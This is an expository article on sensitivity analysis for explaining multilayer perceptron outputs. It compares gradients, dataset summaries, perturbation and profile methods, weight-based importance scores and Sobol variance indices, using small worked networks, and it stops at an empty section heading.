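# Sensitivity analysis as an explanation of multilayer perceptron outputs, and where it falls short

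## What it means to explain a network's output by its inputs

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's output responds when its inputs change. Engineers, hydrologists and economists use it to find out which inputs to a simulation matter. Since the 1990s, researchers have used it the same way on neural networks, especially the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of network. People who have to act on a network's prediction want to know which inputs it came from. Whether sensitivity analysis can tell them depends on what "came from" means, and much of the dispute over using it as an explanation is about that meaning.

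### The multilayer perceptron

An MLP consists of units in layers, with a connection from every unit to every unit of the next layer. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe what happens at one unit: it multiplies each incoming value by the weight of the connection, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear "activation function" to the sum. With n inputs, one hidden layer of m units and a single output, the whole network fits on two lines:

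h_j = φ(b_j + w_j1·x1 + w_j2·x2 + … + w_jn·xn), for each hidden unit j from 1 to m

y = c + v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + … + v_m·h_m

Here the w's and v's are weights, the b's and c are biases, and φ is the activation function. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's error on a set of examples is small.

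Anyone who has the network can read every weight. In a linear regression that would be enough, because an input's coefficient is its effect. An MLP with a linear φ reduces to such a regression. With a nonlinear φ, the weights alone are not enough, for two reasons. First, each input reaches the output through all m hidden units, and it may raise the output through some of them and lower it through others. Second, how strongly a hidden unit responds to one input depends on the unit's weighted sum, which includes all the other inputs, so a large weight can strongly affect one prediction and have no effect on another.

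A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this. Let x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and let

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), y = 1 − h.

The output is then y = min(1, x1 + x2). It equals the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums.

| x1, x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At (0.3, 0.3), a small rise in x1 raises y by the same amount. With the same weights, a small change in x1 at (1, 1) leaves y unchanged because the hidden unit stays at zero.

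Anyone can follow this network from its formula, so it is not opaque, but networks become opaque while they are still small. An MLP with six inputs and ten hidden units already has 81 weights and biases, and few people could look at them and predict what the network will do. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the opacity of such models to their "nested non-linear structure". Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, use the term "black box" even for a model whose inner workings are open to inspection, if those workings are too complex for a person to understand.

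The number of inputs also changes what an explanation can look like. Suppose that the six inputs are engineering variables such as the depth of a beam, the strength of its concrete and the load on it. Each has a name, a unit and the same meaning in every example, so an engineer can check a ranking of them against what she knows of the physics. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 input values. No single pixel value has a meaning that carries over from one photograph to another, because the same position may show sky in one and fur in the next. A list of the most important pixels would be useless to a reader, so researchers draw the scores as a heat map over the picture instead.

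### Two questions about one output

We can ask what would change a prediction or what produced it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars in images. The gradient, the set of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, bears on the question "what makes this image more/less a car?". Scores for this question are called sensitivities. Most people who ask for an explanation want to answer a more basic question, "what makes this image a car?". Scores that aim to answer it are called attributions, and they give each input a share in the output.

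Sensitivities and attributions can rank inputs differently even in a linear model. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a saver with two investments, x1 and x2, whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x2. But if the saver put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from x1 and $10,000 from x2. The attributions therefore rank x1 first, although x2 has the higher sensitivity. Both rankings are correct, but the saver needs the sensitivities to decide where to invest and the attributions to find out where her money came from.

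Ancona and colleagues add that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. Their own figures rule out that the scores are equal, so this must mean that in a linear model, multiplying the sensitivity by the input's value gives the contribution. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses the same product, defining a contribution map as a sensitivity map weighted by the input. For a nonlinear network the product is at best an approximation, because the sensitivity may have been different at points on the way to the final input. In the small network above, both sensitivities are zero at (1, 1), so both products are zero, even though y rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1).

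Attribution has its own difficulty because it needs a baseline for comparison. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the canonical answer for a linear model, in which an input's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its baseline value. These contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions. The investment figures assume a baseline of zero dollars in each investment. If the saver had already held the $100,000 in x1 and wanted to know what her latest decision had earned, the whole difference of $10,000 would be attributed to x2. Nonlinear models have no canonical answer even with a fixed baseline, because the effect of one input may depend on another and someone has to decide how to divide their joint effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free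 of assumptions. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, two methods made for neural networks, divide joint effects differently.

The difference between the questions is easier to see in images. Samek and colleagues discuss a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a rooster, in which yellow flowers cover part of the bird. They say a gradient heat map would highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels to restore the hidden parts would probably raise the score for "rooster". Yet the evidence for a rooster is the red comb and wattle, not the flowers. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives a similar example, an image of a scooter in which stretches of empty street have high sensitivity. According to the paper, this is because motorbike-like shapes in those places would raise the score for "scooter".

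These examples illustrate the difference between the questions convincingly, but they are a little less convincing about the gradient. A partial derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel while the others stay fixed. Painting in half a rooster or a motorbike changes thousands of pixels substantially at once, and the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to how the output would respond. So a high score on the empty street may not answer the question about change very well either.

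Both questions are about the network, not the world outside it. Samek and colleagues describe a system trained to predict the risk of dying of pneumonia. It had learned that asthmatic patients with heart problems were at much lower risk than healthy people. This was true in the data, because doctors watched such patients closely. A correct explanation of the system's output would show asthma as protective, and a doctor who took this for a fact about asthma could do harm. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations, which can be read as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors seldom state these assumptions. The same applies to sensitivities. Here they are useful for finding the error, because a physician who sees the score for asthma will know at once that something is wrong with the model or its data.

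### One prediction or the whole range of inputs

The scores discussed so far are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. Global scores describe the model over a whole range of inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) note in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that the analyst must generally specify a probability distribution over those inputs, which local scores do not require. This choice affects the scores. If x1 and x2 in the small network are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of all cases lie on the plateau where y = 1. If they only range from 0 to 0.5, their sum never exceeds 1, so the output is always x1 + x2.

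The weakness of local scores is that, in a nonlinear model, they may be quite different a short distance from the point where they are computed. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the example of a derivative close to zero, which can occur at either a minimum or an inflection point, so one cannot tell which it is from the derivative alone. It can also occur on a plateau, as in the small network. An analyst who finds a sensitivity of zero at (1, 1) and concludes that the network ignores x1 is mistaken, and one more evaluation, at (0.3, 0.3), would show this.

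Global scores have the opposite fault. They average over many cases, while a patient wants an explanation of her own prediction. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) treat global and local scores as complementary in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey of models that stand in for computationally demanding engineering simulations. In the workflow they favour, engineers first use global sensitivity analysis to find the dominant variables and check that the model is physically realistic, then use local attributions to examine particular designs, such as a failure or an optimum. This suits six named variables much better than it suits pixels, because a global score for a pixel position averages over photographs that show different things at that position.

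(The words are not stable across the literature. Ancona and colleagues call the sensitivities of the investment example "local" attributions and the contributions "global" ones, although the contributions belong to one particular saver.)

Methods also differ in what they require of the analyst. A model-agnostic method requires only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, so it works for a neural network, a decision tree or a physical simulation. Other methods, including the gradient, use the weights. To compute the gradient exactly, the analyst multiplies the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each path from an input to the output, then adds the products. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, does this for all inputs in one backward pass. An analyst without access to the weights can only approximate the gradient, by changing each input slightly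 in turn and running the network again. That takes seven runs for the six engineering variables and 150,529 for the photograph.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity analysis"

In papers on explaining deep networks, "sensitivity analysis" usually means the plain gradient at one input point. Samek and colleagues define the score of an input variable as the absolute value of the partial derivative, and Montavon and colleagues define it as the square. Both definitions rank the variables identically. Montavon and colleagues also note that the squared scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. Because this sum is not the output, the scores divide the function's local variation among the input variables rather than its value.

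Statisticians use the term "sensitivity analysis" much more broadly. Scholbeck and colleagues sort the methods into those that collect finite differences at many points of the input space, those that track changes in the distribution of the output (often its variance), and those that rely on a regression. Only some of these methods involve derivatives, and many need no access to the model's internals. *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines its subject as the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output can be apportioned to the uncertainty in its inputs. Specialists recommend this broader approach, but according to the same page, the word "global" is needed only because most analyses in the literature are local or change one factor at a time.

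The double meaning of "sensitivity analysis" can make a result look more general than it is. A paper that finds the gradient at one image to be a poor explanation of a classifier's decision may well report that "sensitivity analysis" performed badly, though it tested only one local, weight-based method. An index that divides the output's variance over the whole input range is a different quantity, and it could do better or worse on the same network.

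Work on MLPs tends to fall between the two usages. Pizarroso and colleagues call their method sensitivity analysis and compute partial derivatives, as the explainability papers do, but they evaluate them at every sample of a dataset and summarise the results, which turns a local measure into a global score. Scholbeck and colleagues argue for a still broader use of the term, in which all interpretation of machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, since every such method tracks how some output depends on some input. This fairly credits older work that machine-learning researchers have overlooked, but if attribution counts as sensitivity analysis too, one can no longer ask which of the two explains an output better.

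## Measures that vary one input at a time or read the weights

By the early 2000s, researchers had several ways of ranking the inputs of an MLP. One uses the partial derivative. Some change an input by a larger amount and record the change in the output, and others combine the trained weights without running the network. These methods are still in use. *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)* (2025) applies two of them, Garson's weight shares and Lek's profiles, to a network that links gene expression in single cells to prognosis. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) also uses Garson's shares. All of these methods are simple enough to work out by hand on the small network y = min(1, x1 + x2), which makes it easier to see what each one leaves out.

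### The derivative of an MLP

Suppose that input x_i rises by a tiny amount ε while the other inputs stay fixed. Write z_j for the weighted sum in hidden unit j, so that h_j = φ(z_j). The rise then travels through the unit in three steps:

1. The weighted sum z_j changes by w_ji·ε.
2. The unit's value h_j changes by φ′(z_j)·w_ji·ε, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function.
3. The output y changes by v_j·φ′(z_j)·w_ji·ε.

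Adding up the changes through all m hidden units and dividing by ε gives the derivative:

∂y/∂x_i = v_1·φ′(z_1)·w_1i + v_2·φ′(z_2)·w_2i + … + v_m·φ′(z_m)·w_mi

This is the chain rule of calculus. The weights are the same for every case, so only the slopes can make the derivative differ between cases. With ReLU, the slope is 1 if z_j is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a hidden unit either passes on the whole change or blocks it. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, the slope is 0.25 at z_j = 0 and about 0.007 at z_j = 5, so a unit whose z_j is far from zero passes on almost none of the change.

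A network with more hidden layers has more paths from input to output. Pizarroso and colleagues avoid listing them by multiplying matrices that alternate between a layer's weights and the slopes of its units. Their R package, NeuralSens, does this for MLPs from several common R libraries.

In the small network both input weights are −1 and so is the output weight. Hence ∂y/∂x1 = (−1)·φ′(1 − x1 − x2)·(−1) = φ′(1 − x1 − x2), and ∂y/∂x2 is the same. Both derivatives are 1 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1, and 0 wherever it is above, as at (1, 1). (On the line x1 + x2 = 1 the function has a kink and no derivative. NeuralSens uses a slope of 0 there.)

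Derivatives also depend on the units of the inputs. Measuring a beam's depth in metres rather than millimetres makes the derivative a thousand times larger, although the network makes the same predictions. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs first. After the usual normalisation, the derivative gives the change in output per standard deviation of the input, so it depends on how widely the input varied in the data.

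### Summaries over a dataset

NeuralSens summarises the derivatives over a dataset by their mean, standard deviation and root mean square (RMS). Its name for the RMS, "mean squared sensitivity", is misleading because it leaves out the square root. The squared RMS equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so the three numbers are not independent.

If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of the small network's cases lie on the plateau. Each input's derivative therefore has a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an RMS of about 0.71. Unlike the derivative at (1, 1), these scores show that the network uses both inputs.

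The mean can hide an input completely if its derivative is positive in some cases and negative in others. Pizarroso and colleagues simulated data from Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise, with a third input X3 that had no effect, and trained an MLP with ten hidden units on them. All three inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact derivatives are 2·X1, −0.5 and 0, which gives the following summaries:

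| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained network came close to these values. For example, the mean for X3 was −0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.03. The mean alone would make X1 look as irrelevant as X3, although X1 has the largest effect of the three.

Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid. The derivative of its prediction with respect to temperature was negative on cold days, when warmer weather reduces the need for heating, and positive on hot days, when it increases the need for air conditioning. Averaging the derivative over the year would partly cancel the two effects, but plotting it against the date or the temperature shows both.

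Positive and negative sensitivities cannot cancel in the RMS, so it is the safer score for deciding whether to drop an input. Pizarroso and colleagues cite a paper by White and Racine (2001) to support using its square to test whether an input is irrelevant. But the RMS has no sign, so it does not show whether raising the input raises or lowers the output.

The standard deviation is harder to interpret. Pizarroso and colleagues read a value near zero as a linear effect and a larger value as a non-linear one, but they admit that they have no good threshold for "near zero". A more serious problem is that a large standard deviation can mean either that the effect of an input is curved or that it depends on another input. In the model y = x1·x2, for example, the output is a straight line in x1 for any fixed x2, but the slope of that line is x2, so it varies from case to case and its standard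 deviation is above zero.

### Inputs that matter in only part of the range

An input may have no effect in most cases and a strong effect in a few. Both the mean and the RMS may then be small, and an analyst who drops inputs with small scores may drop one that matters. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, propose using a family of averages instead of one. For a number α of at least 1, they raise the absolute derivative at each sample to the power α, average over the samples and take the α-th root. This gives the mean absolute derivative when α = 1 and the RMS when α = 2. As α grows, the largest derivatives count for more, and in the limit only the maximum counts. They plot the result for α from 1 to 16, followed by the maximum, and call the plot an α-curve. An input with a constant derivative has a flat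 curve. In the small network, the curve for each input rises from 0.5 through 0.71 to a maximum of 1.

The paper's main example is Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3, with 50,000 samples of normally distributed inputs. The cube root is very steep near zero and nearly flat elsewhere. X3 seems almost irrelevant by RMS and by two other common methods, input permutation and SHAP. Input permutation shuffles an input's values among the samples and records the change in error. SHAP averages an input's effect over combinations of the other inputs. The α-curve of X3, however, starts low and then climbs steeply, ending above that of X2. The paper presents this as information that the other methods missed, and says that changes in X3 near zero will cause large changes in Y.

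The curve shows the slope correctly, but the claim about large changes is wrong. The derivative with respect to X3 exceeds the derivative with respect to X2 only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, as it is in fewer than 100 of the 50,000 samples. Over that whole band, the cube-root term changes Y by less than 0.03. Moving X3 from −1 to 1 changes Y by 0.2, while the same move in X2 changes it by 4. So the methods that ranked X3 low correctly reflected how little it can change the output. The cube root is also infinitely steep at zero, so the maximum on the plot depends on how close the nearest sample is to zero. The paper warns that extreme derivatives can distort the upper end of a curve.

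The α-curve is more useful for another case that the paper describes, in which one input switches another on. Suppose that x1 ranges from 0 to 1, and that its derivative is 10 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Its mean derivative is 0.1 and its RMS is 1, the same RMS as for an input with a constant derivative of 1. If those 1% are the cases in which a second input has switched x1 on, x1 can then change the output by as much as 10, and dropping it would be a serious mistake. If they are instead the cases in which x1 falls in a narrow band covering 1% of its own range, x1 can never change the output by more than 0.1. The α-curve is the same either way. Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that a steep rise may come from either a non-linear effect or an interaction, and that other methods are needed to tell which. A steep α-curve is a good reason to look at an input again before dropping it,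 but it does not show that the input is important.

They also tried the method on two real datasets. In a network trained on California house prices, longitude had a high sensitivity throughout, while latitude had a lower average but the highest maximum. They suggest that in some places a small step north or south leads from an expensive block to a cheap one, perhaps from the first row of houses by the beach to the second. In a network that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings of 42 people, the patient's sex had the highest mean sensitivity, but by α = 4 two measures of irregular pitch had overtaken it. They connect this with subtypes of the disease. That is possible, but the curves alone cannot show that the steep cases belong to one kind of patient. It would be better to look at which patients they are.

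### Larger changes to one input

Derivatives concern tiny changes, but an engineer may want to know about a change of 20%. Input perturbation answers this directly. Cao, Alkayem and colleagues (2016), in *Advanced Methods in Neural Networks-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, describe it for civil engineering:

1. Run the trained network on the dataset and record its mean squared error.
2. Choose one input and change its value in every example by 5%, leaving the other inputs as they are.
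3. Run the network again and record the new error.
4. Repeat with changes of 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%.
5. Restore the input and do the same with the next one.
6. Rank the inputs by how much the error increased.

For six inputs, this takes 60 runs over the dataset, plus an initial run with the inputs unchanged. Other researchers add random noise to the input instead of changing it by a fixed percentage.

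A larger change can cross a bend in the function. In the small network at (0.6, 0.3), y is 0.9 and its derivative with respect to x1 is 1, so extrapolating from the derivative gives a rise of 0.3 in y when x1 increases by 50% to 0.9. But y reaches its ceiling of 1 and rises by only 0.1. Input perturbation gives the correct figure for this change because it runs the network on the new input instead of extrapolating from a slope.

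The size of a percentage change depends on where zero falls on the input's scale. A 50% change to a temperature of 20 °C is 10 degrees, but if the same temperature is recorded as 293 kelvin, the change is almost 147 degrees. An input with the value zero does not change at all. In normalised data, where zero is the average value, typical cases therefore hardly move and extreme ones move a lot. Changing every input by the same fraction of its standard deviation would avoid both problems.

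Scoring an input by the change in error can also misrepresent its effect on the output. If the network's prediction for some example is too low, a perturbation that raises it can reduce the error, even though the output has moved. Input permutation has the same weakness, and Pizarroso and colleagues found an odd case of it in the California network. Latitude and longitude had the highest derivatives, but their permutation scores were negative, meaning the network predicted better with the locations shuffled. Pizarroso and colleagues treat these scores as misleading because a map of California shows that location has a great effect on prices. But the map is evidence about house prices, not about this network. Shuffling the locations should worsen the predictions of a network that uses them well, so the negative scores may mean that this network used them badly. One could check by measuring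 how much the shuffling changed its outputs, without reference to the true prices.

Lek's profile method, named after the ecologist Sovan Lek, also changes one input at a time but repeats the exercise at several settings of the others. In the version that Cao and colleagues describe, the analyst divides the range of the chosen input into equal steps. At each step she runs the network five times, with all the other inputs at their minimum, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, and at their maximum. She then takes the median of the five outputs and plots it against the chosen input. For x1 in the small network, the outputs are:

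| x1 | x2 = 0 | x2 = 0.25 | x2 = 0.5 | x2 = 0.75 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The median in each row is the entry for x2 = 0.5. A plot of the medians would suggest that x1 matters only up to 0.5, which is true only for that value of x2. The five columns show that x1 matters over its whole range when x2 is 0 and not at all when x2 is 1.

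It is therefore better to plot the curves separately, as Zhang and colleagues (2018) do in *Opening the black box of neural networks*, a tutorial for clinicians. Their network uses simulated data on age, blood lactate and white blood cell count to predict whether a patient will die. They hold the other inputs at six levels, from the minimum to the maximum, and find that the curve for white cells differs widely between levels. They take such differences as a sign that the inputs interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

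The profile method's weakness is that it moves all the other inputs up and down together. Few patients have every measurement at its maximum, and the training data may contain no such case, so the network's output there means little. Pizarroso and colleagues describe a remedy that groups the data into clusters of similar cases and holds the other inputs at the centre of each cluster. These settings are more realistic, but the curves are harder to read because the clusters differ in several inputs at once.

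### Random disturbance of all the inputs

Zeng and Yeung (2003), in *A Quantified Sensitivity Measure for Multilayer Perceptron to Input Perturbation*, use "sensitivity" in a similar sense but for another purpose. They define it as the expected deviation of the output, given an expected deviation of the inputs, over all input patterns in a continuous interval. They derive an approximate formula for a single neuron, then an algorithm that computes the whole network's sensitivity from that of its neurons. The results agreed well with computer simulations. A designer can use such a formula to estimate how much sensor noise or rounding will disturb the output without simulating it.

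This measures the network's robustness, which may not show which inputs matter. Suppose each input to the small network is off by 0.01, up or down with equal probability and independently of the other. Below the plateau, the two errors add up to 0.02 in size half of the time and cancel the other half, so the output is off by 0.01 on average. On the plateau, the errors don't change the output. Each region holds half of the cases, so the expected deviation is about 0.005. With the same errors, the output of the model y = 0.5·x1, which ignores x2, is always off by exactly 0.005. The two models have nearly the same score, even though the network uses both inputs equally and the second model uses only x1.

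An analyst could disturb one input at a time and score each input separately. The scores would measure importance, but the method would just be input perturbation with random changes.

### Reading the weights

Scoring the inputs from the weights alone, without any data, is very fast. Pizarroso and colleagues found that the two usual methods of this kind were the quickest of those they timed.

Garson's method, from 1991, gives each input a percentage. It first divides each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their weights. For input i and hidden unit j, the share is

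s_ji = |w_ji| / (|w_j1| + |w_j2| + … + |w_jn|).

It then multiplies each share by the size of the unit's output weight, |v_j|, adds the results over the hidden units, and rescales the totals to sum to 100%. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of the chemical treatment of plant material, gives the formula in this form.

Other papers give a different formula under the same name. Cao and colleagues leave out the output weights. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* includes them in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, where they cancel, leaving the same shorter formula. The difference can be large. For example, if two hidden units have input weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) and output weights 0.1 and 10, the second unit almost entirely determines the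 output, and it responds mainly to x2. With the output weights, Garson's method gives x1 about 25% and x2 about 75%. Without them, it gives 50% each, and a hidden unit with an output weight of zero would count as much as any other. The longer formula is clearly preferable, and anyone who reports "Garson importance" should say which formula they used.

The connection-weight method, which Olden and colleagues introduced later, keeps the signs. The score of input i is

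v_1·w_1i + v_2·w_2i + … + v_m·w_mi.

This score is the derivative from the chain rule with every slope φ′(z_j) replaced by 1. If the activation function is linear, the slopes are 1 and the score is exact, so one can read the contributions directly from the weights, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes. In an MLP with ReLU units, the score equals the derivative at any point where all the hidden units are active, but generally not elsewhere.

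In the small network, Garson's method gives 50% to each input, and the connection-weight method gives each a score of (−1)·(−1) = 1. Both methods treat the inputs equally, which is right. But neither method's scores would change if we changed the bias of the hidden unit from 1 to −1. The hidden unit would then be ReLU(−1 − x1 − x2), which is zero for all inputs between 0 and 1, so the output would always be 1. Garson's method would still give each input 50%. It cannot show that no input matters, because its scores always add up to 100%.

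Weight-product formulas include neither the biases nor the input values, so they don't account for the slopes of the activation function, which depend on both.

The methods also differ in how they treat paths with opposite effects. The network y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) computes the absolute value of x1, but its connection-weight score for x1 is 1 − 1 = 0, as if x1 had no effect. The signs cancel in the score even though the two hidden units are never active at the same time. Garson's method can fail in the opposite way, by giving importance to an input whose effects do cancel. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x1), with output weights 5 and −5, and a third computes ReLU(x2) with output weight 1. The first two always cancel, so the output depends only on x2, yet Garson's method gives x1 about 91% of the importance.

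These faults may not show on easy data. Pizarroso and colleagues trained an MLP on the well-known iris flower dataset and compared the scores for one species. The mean derivatives resembled the connection-weight scores, and the RMS derivatives resembled Garson's, as expected, since the first two measures have signs and the last two do not. This agreement is some reassurance for people who have published weight-based rankings, but one small network does not show how often the methods agree in general. When the data are available, there is little reason other than speed to prefer the weight products, because the derivative uses the same weights together with the correct slopes.

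### Inputs that act together

In the small network at (1, 1), lowering x1 to 0 leaves y at 1, because x2 alone is enough to keep it there. Lowering x2 instead also leaves y at 1, but lowering both takes y to 0. So an analyst who changes one input at a time from this point will conclude that neither matters, however large the changes.

The effect of changing both inputs equals the effect of changing x1 alone, plus the effect of changing x2 alone, plus a remainder called the interaction. Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 0) gives −1 = 0 + 0 − 1, so the whole effect is interaction. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives 1 = 1 + 1 − 1, so each input seems able to produce the full output by itself, and the two separate effects add up to twice the actual change. The one-at-a-time results therefore depend heavily on the starting point, and they don't add up to the actual change from either point.

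One might hope that averaging derivatives over the dataset would solve this. It solves part of the problem, since the mean of 0.5 shows that both inputs matter somewhere, but it does not reveal that one can stand in for the other. Compare the small network with a second one that has two hidden units:

y = 1 − ReLU(0.5 − x1) − ReLU(0.5 − x2)

For inputs between 0 and 1, this equals min(x1, 0.5) + min(x2, 0.5). Each input raises the output until it reaches 0.5 and has no effect after that, whatever the value of the other, so there is no interaction. With uniform inputs, the measures come out as follows (each score is the same for x1 and x2):

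| | y = min(1, x1 + x2) | y = min(x1, 0.5) + min(x2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean derivative | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garson's share | 50% | 50% |
| Connection-weight score | 1 | 1 |
| y at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| y after lowering x1 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| y after lowering x1 to 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y after lowering both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The α-curves are identical too, because in both networks each derivative is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half. A 50% perturbation at (1, 1) would not distinguish the networks either. Yet someone asking whether the output depends on x1 at (1, 1) should get different answers for the two networks, because if x1 failed completely, the first network would give the same output and the second would lose half of it.

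Lek's separate curves do distinguish the two networks. In the second, changing x2 only shifts the curve for x1 up or down, while in the first it also changes the curve's shape. Another approach is to compute second derivatives, which measure how the effect of x1 changes with x2. Pizarroso and colleagues planned to add these to NeuralSens. Second derivatives work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. With ReLU they are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they do not exist, so they would also miss the interaction in the small network.

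Changing several inputs together can reveal interactions that changing one at a time misses, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each input is set to either a low or a high value, testing every combination takes 64 runs for six inputs and more than a million for twenty. Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions, and they can be estimated from many randomly sampled combinations without running every one.

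## Measures that divide the variance of the output

Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, so it needs no starting point. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, finds the variance of the output over those distributions, and divides that variance among the inputs and their interactions. Ilya Sobol introduced the best-known measures of this kind in the early 1990s.

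### Splitting the variance

Suppose that the inputs are independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. A model of two inputs then splits into four terms:

f(x1, x2) = f_0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2)

Here f_0 is the mean output. The term f_1(x1) is the mean output for a given value of x1, minus f_0, and f_2(x2) is the same for x2. The interaction, f_12, is what remains of the output after subtracting these three terms. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. With more inputs, there are also terms for triples and larger groups. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) gives the general form, which has 2^D − 1 variance terms for D inputs, or 63 for six.

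Few people want 63 numbers, so analysts usually report two for each input. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define them as follows, writing X_−i for all the inputs except X_i:

First-order Sobol index: S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Total Sobol index: T_i = E[Var(Y | X_−i)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index of an input X_i is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the value of X_i. An engineer can use it to decide which input to measure more precisely. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except X_i. It includes all the interactions involving X_i, and if it is zero, the engineer can fix X_i at any value without affecting the output.

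For the small network y = min(1, x1 + x2), with independent inputs uniform between 0 and 1, we can work out both indices by hand:

1. The hidden unit h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) has a mean of 1/6 and a mean square of 1/12. Its variance is 1/12 − 1/36 = 1/18. Since y = 1 − h, the output has the same variance, and its mean is 5/6.
2. For a given x1, the mean output is 1 − (1 − x1)²/2. This curve rises from 0.5 at x1 = 0 to 1 at x1 = 1, and its variance is 1/45.
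3. The first-order index of x1 is therefore (1/45)/(1/18) = 0.4. By symmetry, x2 has the same index.
4. The two first-order indices add up to 0.8, so the interaction accounts for the other 0.2.
5. Each total index is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The total indices add up to 1.2 rather than 1 because both of them include the interaction.

An input can have a first-order index of zero and still affect the output. If y = x1·x2 and both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, fixing either input at any value leaves the mean output at zero, so both first-order indices are 0. The interaction accounts for all the variance, so both total indices are 1.

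### Estimating the indices from samples

Nobody can do these integrals by hand for a trained network with many hidden units, but an analyst can estimate the indices just by running it. The usual procedure is:

1. Draw N random cases from the input distributions and put them in a table A, with one row per case and one column per input. Draw another N cases for a second table, B.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the result A_i.
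3. Run the network on every row of A, B and the D mixed tables, which takes N(D + 2) runs.
4. Compare A with A_i. Each pair of rows differs only in input i, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of the total index.
5. Compare B with A_i. Each pair of rows shares only input i, so the covariance of their outputs estimates the numerator of the first-order index. A common formula for it is the mean of f(B)·(f(A_i) − f(A)).
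6. Divide both numerators by the variance of the outputs.

Suppose one row of A is (0.3, 0.3) and the matching row of B is (0.9, 0.6). The matching row of A_1 is (0.9, 0.3). In the small network, the outputs are 0.6 for A, 1 for B and 1 for A_1. This row contributes 0.5·(0.6 − 1)² = 0.08 to the average for the total index and 1·(1 − 0.6) = 0.4 to the average for the first-order index. The correct averages are about 0.033 and 0.022, so a single row can't give a usable estimate. With random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many rows, and N is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

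The procedure is model-agnostic. It works with ReLU units, whose second derivatives miss interactions, because it needs no derivatives at all.

### What the indices show about the small network

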